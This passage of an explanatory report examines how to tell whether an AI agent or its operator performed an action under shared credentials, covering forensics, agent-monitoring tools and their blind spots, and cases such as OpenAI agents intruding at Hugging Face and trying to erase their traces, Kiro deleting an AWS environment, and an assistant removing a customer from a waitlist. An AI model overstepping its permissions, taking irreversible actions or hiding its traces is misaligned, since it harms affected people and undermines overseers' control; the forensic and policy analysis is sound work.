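3. **Follow the process ancestry.** Find the process that connected to the database, then its parent, and continue until you reach a harness, a terminal window, a scheduler or something unexpected.
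4. **Check for signs of a person.** These include unlocking the screen, pressing keys, approving a prompt and touching a hardware key.
5. **Test the rival explanations.** For each one, write down what it should have left behind, and look for that.

Monitoring software can do much of steps 2 and 3 as events happen. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF, a way of running small programs inside the Linux kernel, to record the harness's decrypted traffic with the model alongside the computer's activity. It connects a model's reply to later actions through process ancestry, closeness in time, and matching text such as file names and commands. The company has to install such a tool before the incident and protect the recordings, which will contain any password the agent sent to the model.

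The signs in step 4 are more useful when present than when absent. An unlocked screen at 02:12 would be a good reason to suspect Ana. But if the deletion isn't in her shell's command history, that proves little, because anyone using her account can remove a line from it.

For step 5, it helps to look at the events around the deletion. Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ similarly recommends examining what happened before and after an attempted access in IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*. An agent that cleared the wrong database while testing would probably have edited code beforehand and read the test results afterwards. An intruder might have copied data first, or tried Ana's other credentials.

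### Cases that the procedure can get wrong

Suppose the agent suggested the deletion command in a message and Ana pasted it into a terminal. The transcript contains the command's text but no matching tool call, and the process ancestry leads to her terminal. An investigator who searches the transcript only for the table's name will wrongly conclude that the agent ran the command. The report should state that the agent wrote the command and Ana ran it, since the company may want to respond to both acts.

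A script that runs later is harder to trace. The agent could write a script at 23:55 that deletes files, and the system's scheduler could run it at 02:14. The process ancestry then leads to the scheduler, and the deletion happens more than two hours after the model's reply. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu et al., 2026) argues that tools such as AgentSight fail in cases like this. Its own tool labels each exchange with the model, stores the label in the kernel, and passes it on to the resulting processes, files and network connections. If an unrelated program later uses a labelled file, the tool can still trace the action to the original exchange. The tool slowed the system by less than 8% in experiments, and in case studies it traced attacks that had passed from one process to another through stored files. *Agent-Warden* (2026) also tracks processes and files through delayed execution, using four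 fixed rules, but it doesn't try to infer what the model intended.

Without such a tool, the investigator can search the transcript for the call that created the script. OpenClaw's transcripts include what the agent wrote to the file, so the investigator can compare that with the script that ran. If the deletion appears only in the script that ran, somebody changed the file outside the agent's tools, and Ana becomes a more likely suspect.

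A background job that the agent started at midnight can also outlive the session and lose its link to the harness. OpenClaw logs each scheduled job separately, and these logs are easy to overlook. OpenClaw can also start subagents, which take on part of a task. The instructions in a subagent's transcript are labeled "user" even though the main agent wrote them, so an investigator could blame Ana for an instruction she never gave.

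Malware running under Ana's account can add entries to the transcript. It can also start the genuine harness, as the malicious program in the Nx attack did. In step 3, the investigator should therefore trace past the harness to whatever started it. Elastic Security Labs' *Hugging Face breach*, from a company that sells detection software, gives related advice to defenders. It recommends watching for outcomes such as access to credential files and connections to unusual addresses, rather than trusting everything an agent's processes do.

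Even when the agent clearly ran a command, its operator may have asked for it. Gruber and Hilgert suggest classifying each action as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent on its own, or indeterminate. If Ana wrote "clean up the old test data" at 23:40, the deletion might belong in the second category. The category matters for deciding who is responsible, which the next section discusses.

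### Weighing the evidence in Ana's case

Investigators can combine several findings by using likelihood ratios. A finding's likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing it if the agent sent the deletion, divided by the chance of seeing it if Ana did. The calculation starts with the odds before looking at the evidence and multiplies them by each ratio:

```
odds after = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ...
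```

The numbers in this example are invented. The company starts with odds of 1 to 1 between Ana and her agent. It finds a matching tool call in the transcript. Its device-management server received a message at 23:52 that Ana's screen had locked, and no later message that it had unlocked.

| Finding | Chance if the agent sent the deletion | Chance if Ana sent it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
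| Matching tool call in the transcript | 90% | 3% | 30 |
| Screen still locked | 80% | 10% | 8 |

Neither finding is conclusive. Ana could have connected to the laptop from another device without unlocking the screen. The agent could also have tried the same command and failed moments before she ran it, which would leave a matching call in the transcript. But the two findings are roughly independent, so the company can multiply their ratios. The odds are 1 × 30 × 8 = 240 to 1 that the agent sent the command, a probability of about 99.6%.

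Suppose the company finds the same tool call in the harness's runtime log and in the telemetry. If it also gives each of these a ratio of 30, the odds become 1 × 30 × 30 × 30 × 8 = 216,000 to 1. That is far too high, because the same harness wrote all three records about the same event. If the agent tried the command and failed before Ana typed it, all three would contain the misleading call. Once the company has the transcript, the other two records should have ratios close to 1, and the odds should stay near 240 to 1.

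The calculation also assumes that nobody edited the transcript. If Ana deleted the table by mistake at 02:14 and the company didn't collect her laptop until 09:00, she had almost seven hours to add a tool call to the transcript, which is a text file. Suppose that, if she sent the command herself, this possibility raises the chance of finding the call from 3% to 30%. The ratio then falls from 30 to 3.

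| Evidence used | Calculation | Odds that the agent sent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered transcript and locked screen | 1 × 30 × 8 | 240 to 1 |
| Three harness records treated as independent, and locked screen | 1 × 30 × 30 × 30 × 8 | 216,000 to 1 (wrong) |
| Transcript that Ana could have edited, and locked screen | 1 × 3 × 8 | 24 to 1 |
| Telemetry sent at 02:14, and locked screen | 1 × 30 × 8 | 240 to 1 |

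With the editable transcript, the chance that the company is wrongly blaming the agent rises from about 1 in 240 to 1 in 25. The telemetry added almost nothing to a transcript that nobody could have edited, but now it is very useful. Ana couldn't change it after it left the laptop, so its ratio is still 30 if it includes the command. The ratio is lower if it shows only that the agent ran some shell command at 02:14.

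These odds compare only Ana and her agent. A locked screen is just as likely if malware sent the command as if the agent did, so the ratio for that finding is 1. If malware would have forged the tool call 30% of the time, the transcript's ratio is 90% divided by 30%, or 3. Starting again from even odds, the company would be only 75% sure that it was the agent. Malware on an ordinary laptop is probably less likely than even odds imply, but the company should examine the disk before it assumes so.

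The starting odds that the agent acted rather than Ana are also a judgment. If the act happened after midnight and Ana never works that late, the company might start at 10 to 1 that the agent did it. It then can't count the late hour again as separate evidence.

### Recognizing an agent by how it behaves

If the laptop's records are missing, the act itself may contain clues to who performed it, especially on websites, which can record how visitors type, scroll and move the mouse. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and wrote in a forum. Seven browsing agents completed 1,000 runs each, and 56 students completed 546 in total. A classifier that used only behavior achieved an F1 score of 0.9994, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. With only browser details such as fonts and screen size, the score was 0.82.

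The agents behaved very differently from the students. Several pasted text or filled in fields without pressing any keys. Those that typed averaged less than 10 milliseconds between keys, far less than the students did. ChatGPT Agent sometimes identified its computer as a Mac but pasted with the Windows shortcut. Wang and colleagues warn that future agents may behave more like people. The students repeated each task three times, and the paper describes a simple 80/20 split between training and test data, so the same students may appear in both. The near-perfect score may therefore not hold for people who weren't in the training data.

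Detectors that sort visitors only into humans and bots can mistake AI agents for humans. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser. Three of their four two-way detectors each classified between 30% and 39% of these sessions as human, while the fourth classified none as human. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category, their detectors identified every agent session correctly in all 30 runs.

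Those detectors recognized Playwright, the software that passed Claude's actions to the browser, rather than how a model reasons. Playwright doesn't produce the continuous stream of movements that a physical mouse does, and replaying recorded human mouse movements didn't hide this. An agent that controls the browser by other means might not leave the same trace. The detectors may also have partly learned to tell the tasks apart, because the people were solving CAPTCHAs while Claude filled in forms, read articles and did other tasks.

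These methods could help if someone had deleted Ana's table through a web dashboard that recorded mouse movements. A database client sends none, so the only remaining evidence of this kind is the timing of commands. In *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), decoy servers recorded more than eight million interactions over three months, but only a handful of sessions might have involved a language model. One of these had a median response time of 1.7 seconds, which suggested an agent. In another, the gaps often exceeded 10 seconds, which suggested a person, although according to the paper it could have been a slow agent. A coding agent that waits for a long test or for its operator's approval will also be slow, so a long gap is weak evidence of who sent the next command.

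Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used timing on a much larger scale. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, many of which run on OpenClaw and check the site at intervals of four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent on its own schedule would post at regular intervals and that a person who told it to post would disturb the pattern. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their mean. Intervals of 3, 4 and 5 hours have a coefficient of about 0.2, while intervals of 1, 1 and 10 hours have the same mean but a coefficient of about 1.1. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

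Of 55,932 agents observed over two weeks, 9,838 had posted at least five times, which was enough to classify them. By Li's thresholds, 15.3% of these were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. But Li had no list of posts that people were known to have prompted, so the classification's error rate is unknown.

Li's main check was a shutdown of the site, after which operators had to log their agents in again. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, and concludes that human-influenced agents came back first. Elsewhere, Li attributes a high share of regular posters in the first few days to scheduled agents, which supposedly needed no manual step and resumed before people did. The two figures cover different periods and could both be right, but the explanations contradict each other. Li also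 says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, although the start and end times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart.

*Form Without Function* (2026) gives a stronger reason for doubt. It examined 100 of Moltbook's most active agents and found irregular timing in 99 of them, although their median intervals were under four minutes. The busiest performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person could do by hand. This study included comments, while Li used only posts, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, irregular timing is weak evidence that a person acted. It would be weaker still for Ana's agent, which has no fixed schedule for a person to disturb.

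Code is also hard to attribute by its content. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 GitHub repositories, removed the agents' signatures and trained detectors to recognize the agents' work. Given one agent commit and one human commit, the best detector rated the agent's as more likely to be an agent's about 86% of the time. But agents made only 5.9% of the commits in the test data, and at that share, at most 33.2% of the commits a detector flagged were labelled as an agent's.

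In the terms of Ana's case, such a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 8, so it raises odds of 1 to 16 that an agent made a commit to only about 1 to 2. The true figure may be somewhat better, because Horikawa and colleagues had to count unsigned agent commits as human. However, the detectors relied mostly on message length and change size. The typical Claude Code message had 73 words and the typical human one had 10, but an operator could remove that difference by asking for short messages. When trained without Claude Code's commits, one detector was barely better than chance at recognizing them.

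Telling agents apart seems easier. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, achieved an F1 score of 97.2% in identifying which of five agents had produced a pull request, using 33,580 examples. That helps only if the investigator already knows an agent was involved. *AgenTag* (2026) added 6,618 pull requests labelled as human, but Horikawa and colleagues note that 5% of these contained explicit signs of an agent. They also describe a maintainer who rejected a pull request with 8,770 added lines as probably AI-generated. The contributor replied that AI had only completed lines of code, and the available evidence couldn't show who was right.

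Security companies report similar confusion in ordinary web traffic. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* reports findings from Cequence, which sells protection against bots. During one week in October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a well-known AI agent. All of them were failed sign-in attempts by attackers trying stolen passwords.

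Cequence also found real traffic on a telecom company's website from agents that identified themselves as ordinary desktop browsers. The agents signed in, passed the second login check and looked at customers' bills. When a new browser version came out, customers took about two weeks to switch, but about 98% of the agent traffic switched within 48 hours, which suggests that a single operator was updating many cloud browsers at once. The reasoning is plausible, but the report gives no error rates, and the method wouldn't work for Ana, whose agent uses the same browser as she does.

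### Two sets of logs at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 left far more evidence than Ana's case. According to SC Media, investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13 from Hugging Face's own logs and from agent logs on an outside machine that the agent had taken over and used as a base. The agent's logs could also show preparations and failed attempts elsewhere, which Hugging Face's logs would not contain.

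An action that appears in both sets of records is usually hard to dispute, because someone would have to falsify records on two organizations' machines. It is conceivable that the agent in this attack could have done so, because it had gained administrator rights on both sides. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent investigation based on public information, reports that agents tried to remove traces of their work.

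The security team behind the SC Media article had a third source, two public repositories where the agent had stored tools and stolen files. The team retrieved 510 of the 544 items. The upload times cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours, but they provide a check on the other two sets for that period.

Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open language model, to help analyze the material, according to its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Elastic Security Labs adds that the safety filters of commercial models had blocked the attack data. A company that expects to need a model for this work should test one on sample attack logs in advance, and people should check the important steps against the original records.

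The reconstruction established what the agent did, but OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible from an exchange with Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes the exchange, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some of its credentials, but Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them.

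## Who answers for what was done with shared credentials

Suppose the investigators conclude that Ana's agent sent the deletion request. Her manager still has to decide whether to discipline her, and can't do that from the logs alone. "Who did it?" can mean which process acted, whose authority it used, or who should answer for the result.

### Process, authority and responsibility

The process is the running program that sent the command. The authority is the permission under which the database accepted it. Responsibility is the duty to explain what happened, repair it or accept the consequences. The table gives five versions of Ana's case. Reasonable people could dispute the judgments in the last column.

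| What happened at 02:14 | Process that acted | Authority it used | Who should mainly answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana typed the command into the wrong window | A client she started | Ana's | Ana |
| The agent ran a test against production, and Ana had ignored a rule against unattended agents | A client the agent started | Ana's | Ana |
| The same, but her manager had told developers to run agents overnight with their own logins | A client the agent started | Ana's | The manager |
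| The agent followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in a package's documentation | A client the agent started | Ana's | The attacker |
| Malware on the laptop used her password | The malware | Ana's | The intruder |

The database would log the same account for every row, because it records only the authority used. The process is also the same in the second and third rows, so the company couldn't tell them apart even with a perfect technical record. It would need the manager's message to the developers.

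Authority is also ambiguous, because a system can permit actions the operator never asked for. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, highlighted a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant reserved classes earlier than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The booking system let it do this, but the user hadn't explicitly approved the removal and the assistant couldn't reverse it. Ana's password likewise allowed its holder to delete tables, although she had asked only for a working test.

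### The older rule against shared accounts

Security standards required individual accounts long before AI agents existed. PCI DSS, which covers companies that handle card payments, requires a unique ID for each user. Version 4 allows shared accounts only as an exception, for a limited time and with management's approval, and the company must still be able to trace every action to an individual. US health-privacy rules also require a unique name or number for each user of systems that hold electronic patient records.

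If five nurses share a login and one of them looks up a neighbor's records, the hospital can't tell which one did it, and the other four remain under suspicion. When a nurse leaves, the hospital has to change the password for everybody. People may also take less care when nobody can trace a mistake to them.

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, calls for organizations to identify each user uniquely and to associate that identity with the processes that act on the user's behalf. Its non-repudiation control calls for evidence that an individual, or a process acting for an individual, performed an action.

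This wording suits ordinary programs but fits agents badly. If Ana lends her password to a colleague, she clearly breaks the rule against shared accounts. If she lets an agent use it, the log becomes just as ambiguous, but the company has arguably complied, because the agent isn't another individual and its processes carry her identity, as the catalogue requires.

### The Trojan horse defence

When two parties can use the same account, each can blame the other for what was done with it. A version of this in criminal courts is the Trojan horse defence, in which the defendant claims that malware on the computer carried out the act.

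In 2003, a British jury acquitted Aaron Caffrey, a teenager accused of an attack that had disrupted computers at the Port of Houston in Texas. Both sides accepted that the attack came from his computer, but Caffrey claimed that intruders had planted a Trojan on it. Examiners found attack software but no trace of a Trojan. Caffrey said the Trojan could have erased itself, which the prosecution's expert disputed. Juries don't give reasons, so nobody knows how this one weighed the missing Trojan, but tracing the attack to Caffrey's computer wasn't enough to prove his guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

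In another British case that year, prosecutors dropped charges against Karl Schofield over illegal images on his computer after they accepted expert evidence that a Trojan could have put them there.

Civil courts generally decide which account is more likely, and many workplace inquiries use a similar standard, so Ana's employer wouldn't need proof beyond reasonable doubt. With the invented figures from the previous section, the odds that the agent sent the command were 24 to 1 even with a transcript that Ana could have edited, which easily meets that standard.

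Ana's claim that the agent did it would be easier to believe than Caffrey's claim about a Trojan, because nobody disputes that an agent with access to her password was running on her laptop. But it would help her less, because she started the agent herself, whereas Caffrey's Trojan, if it existed, belonged to a stranger. Even if she proves that the agent sent the command, she may still have been careless to leave it running with a production password.

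The same overlap could let a dishonest employee delete a table on purpose while an agent was running and then blame the agent.

### Whether the operator answers for everything

Under a simple rule, operators would answer for whatever happens under their login. The operator decides when to start the agent, what to ask for and which safeguards to leave on, and she benefits from its work. If she has to answer for the damage, she has a reason to take care. The company also doesn't have to spend a week finding out who sent a command, so giving the agent a separate name adds little under this rule.

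This works well in the second row of the table, where Ana ignored a rule that would have prevented the loss, but badly in the third, where she did what her manager told her. Even if Ana accepts all the blame, the company still has to find the cause before it can choose the right repair.

Supporters of separate names argue that they help after an incident. If the deletion came from `ana_agent`, the company could disable that account at 02:15 and Ana could still work at 09:00, whereas if it came from her own account, the company would have to lock her out too. A separate name also protects her from suspicion over commands she didn't send, as long as the agent can't use her credentials.

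Others worry that if a log records only an agent's name, as it would with the shared `coding-agent` account, nobody can tell from it which person was responsible. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can sanction an AI system or hold it answerable. An agent's name in a log therefore can't replace a person's.

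This is a good argument against names that identify only the agent, but not against separate names. A delegated token or a register that links each agent to its owner can identify both. With the register, the company could trace `ana_agent` to Ana, who could then explain that her manager had told her to leave the agent running. The company should ask the owner first, and decide whether she is at fault only after hearing her answer.

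It is reasonable to start by assuming that operators answer for everything done with shared credentials, provided that they can rebut the assumption. Separate names for the operator and the agent make a rebuttal possible. Without them, Ana has to show that she didn't act herself by proving, for example, that she was asleep.

### Contracts made by software

Contract law has dealt with a similar problem for decades because companies let software place and accept orders. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, recognizes contracts that "electronic agents" form with each other, even if no person reviewed the terms. The term covers any program that acts without a person's review, including software much simpler than today's AI agents. A federal law from 2000 also recognizes such contracts, as long as the agent's action is legally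 attributable to the person the contract would bind.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act, which can include what a program does on their behalf. Any kind of evidence can be used to prove this, including evidence of how well a security procedure worked. A login with someone's password therefore supports the claim that they placed an order but doesn't settle it.

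The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the UN's commission on trade law (UNCITRAL), is a template countries can use for their own laws. If the parties haven't agreed on a method of attribution, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on an action that the user couldn't reasonably have expected if that party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it.

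Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer who authorizes a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000. During several days of negotiation, the buyer notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Reid and colleagues expect the buyer to have to use the marketplace's dispute process. The model law's rule on surprises probably wouldn't help the buyer, because the seller had no reason to suspect that the limit had changed.

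These rules protect outsiders who deal with a company and can't see how it runs its software. They wouldn't settle whether Ana or her manager should answer for the deleted table, because deleting it didn't create a contract. If her agent had ordered $20,000 of cloud servers with her company login, the supplier could probably hold the company to the order. The company would still have to decide who was at fault.

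### The AWS outage

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AI coding tool had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, in December 2025. According to people familiar with the matter, engineers let Amazon's own tool, Kiro, change a system, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment. Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated such tools as extensions of their operators and gave them the same permissions. The engineers involved didn't need a second person's approval, as they normally would for such changes.

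Amazon replied that the cause was "user error" rather than AI. An engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The company described the event as very limited, affecting one cost-tracking service in one region, and denied the newspaper's claim that a second incident had affected AWS.

The accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. The Financial Times described which process acted, while Amazon described the permissions that process used. Both can be right, and the deletion may have required the tool's decision as well as the engineer's permissions.

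Amazon is right that the permissions would have let an engineer make the same change by hand, but that doesn't show that an engineer would have chosen to delete the whole environment. "User error" also leaves unclear who made the mistake, since the person who ran Kiro may not have been the one who set up the role. Amazon's public reply didn't include the logs that could settle these points.

Amazon's fixes are more informative than its choice of words. The company said it had introduced safeguards including mandatory peer review for access to production. Peer review would help prevent mistakes by either a person or an agent, which suggests that Amazon saw more to fix than one engineer's behavior.

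### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon has also argued almost the opposite, in a lawsuit over another company's agent. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet that runs on the user's computer and includes an assistant that can shop for her. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, the assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The assistant works in her logged-in session, so Amazon receives her cookie from her address, as with Ana's browser.

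Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products couldn't use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to send a client name that would have let Amazon recognize and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA prohibits accessing a computer without authorization, so the case depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers.

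Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser feature that fills in a customer's address. It argued that its own computers never entered Amazon's systems, because Amazon sent pages to the customer's browser and the screenshots traveled separately. Amazon replied that the assistant, unlike a passive feature, decides where to click. It wanted the court to attribute the assistant's actions to Perplexity because Perplexity's servers sent the instructions.

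On March 9, 2026, a district court sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court considered Perplexity's access unauthorized by Amazon, even if customers had permitted it. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order during the appeal, Retail Insight Network reports, and overturned it on August 4.

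The appeals court held that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes," according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). It also mattered that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, as Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains. The court worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges, so it applied the principle that courts should read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favor.

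The decision is too narrow to establish the rule that operators answer for everything. It covers only the meaning of "access" in these two laws, on the evidence then before the court. The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, including the law on civil wrongs. They also noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

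That could leave customers exposed. In a comment on the decision, posted below McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against them instead. He also recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets. He thinks courts may now examine how much each provider does to help its users, and a provider that does too much could become the legally relevant actor, though nobody yet knows how much help that would take.

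On August 18, Amazon asked for a rehearing (Yona, 2026). It argued that the decision had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for AI agents (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). A software industry association supported the request, complaining that the decision makes it very uncertain when a company operating an agent is responsible for what the agent does (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). On September 10, the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

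The case continues in the district court, where Amazon has amended its claims. At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about what Perplexity's own employees did, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By December 1, the judge had removed part of the amended lawsuit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon can now try to prove those claims, but the ruling doesn't decide whether Perplexity broke the law.

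A separate name also makes an agent easier to block, which is why Amazon wanted the assistant to identify itself. Customers who want an agent to shop for them, and companies that sell such agents, therefore have a reason to keep the agent looking like the customer. Ana's company doesn't have this problem with its own database, but it might with outside services that ban or restrict agents.

### What official guidance asked for in 2026

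Governments have mostly advised organizations to separate agents' identities and to decide in advance who is responsible. On May 1, cyber agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) released joint guidance, according to CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises developers to build each agent as a "distinct principal" with its own keys or certificates. It advises organizations to keep a register of agents, refuse access to any agent or key that isn't in it, prevent agents from writing to logs, and define legal accountability and ownership of risk in their policies. It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out letting Ana's agent use a production password unsupervised.

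One of the guidance's examples shows why giving an agent its own identity isn't enough. An attacker takes over a tool used by a purchasing agent and uses the agent's excessive permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs correctly show the agent's identity, so the activity appears legitimate and the company takes longer to notice the attack.

In July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the second Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on agents includes a principle called traceable identity, under which organizations should establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorization. Bengio and colleagues also cite the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online logins, which argues that agents should no longer act as if they were the user.

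According to the companion report, agent developers build the systems that issue credentials and record who authorized an agent, while the organizations that deploy agents set identity policies and manage the credentials. If an agent keeps running after the session in which its user authorized it, organizations need a clear policy on whether its credentials expire, pass to someone else or require new authorization. Ana's agent was in roughly this position after she went to bed.

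Reid and colleagues' August report has the most precise vocabulary. It distinguishes causal attribution, which establishes which agent caused an outcome, from principal attribution, which establishes who authorized the agent's action. In a "principal attribution failure", an organization has identified the agent at fault but can't trace it to an accountable principal, which here means a person or organization. This can happen for several reasons:

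- The agent uses a service account that several principals share, or that belongs to none.
- The agent serves several people, and nobody records whose task it was doing.
- The identity system doesn't link agents to the people accountable for them.

Ana's case is almost the reverse, because the database log identifies an accountable person but gives no sign that an agent was involved. Reid and colleagues address both problems by advising against letting agents use shared credentials or those of the person they work for. They add that mature standards provide the technology to do this. That is true inside a company that controls its own services, but Ana can't make an outside service accept a token that names both the person and the agent.

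Reid and colleagues also suggest assigning accountability to roles in advance, such as a system's owner or the person who approves changes, so that it doesn't depend on finding a single culprit afterwards. This is the most useful advice for Ana's company, since several people may have contributed to the deletion.

None of these documents specifies how much blame an operator deserves, so the company has to write its own rule. It could make Ana answerable for the tasks she gives her agent and for any safeguard she turns off. Her manager would answer for telling developers to run agents overnight, and the database's owner would answer for which accounts can delete tables. If the company hasn't given Ana a separate account for the agent, it shouldn't treat her name in the log as proof that she was at fault.
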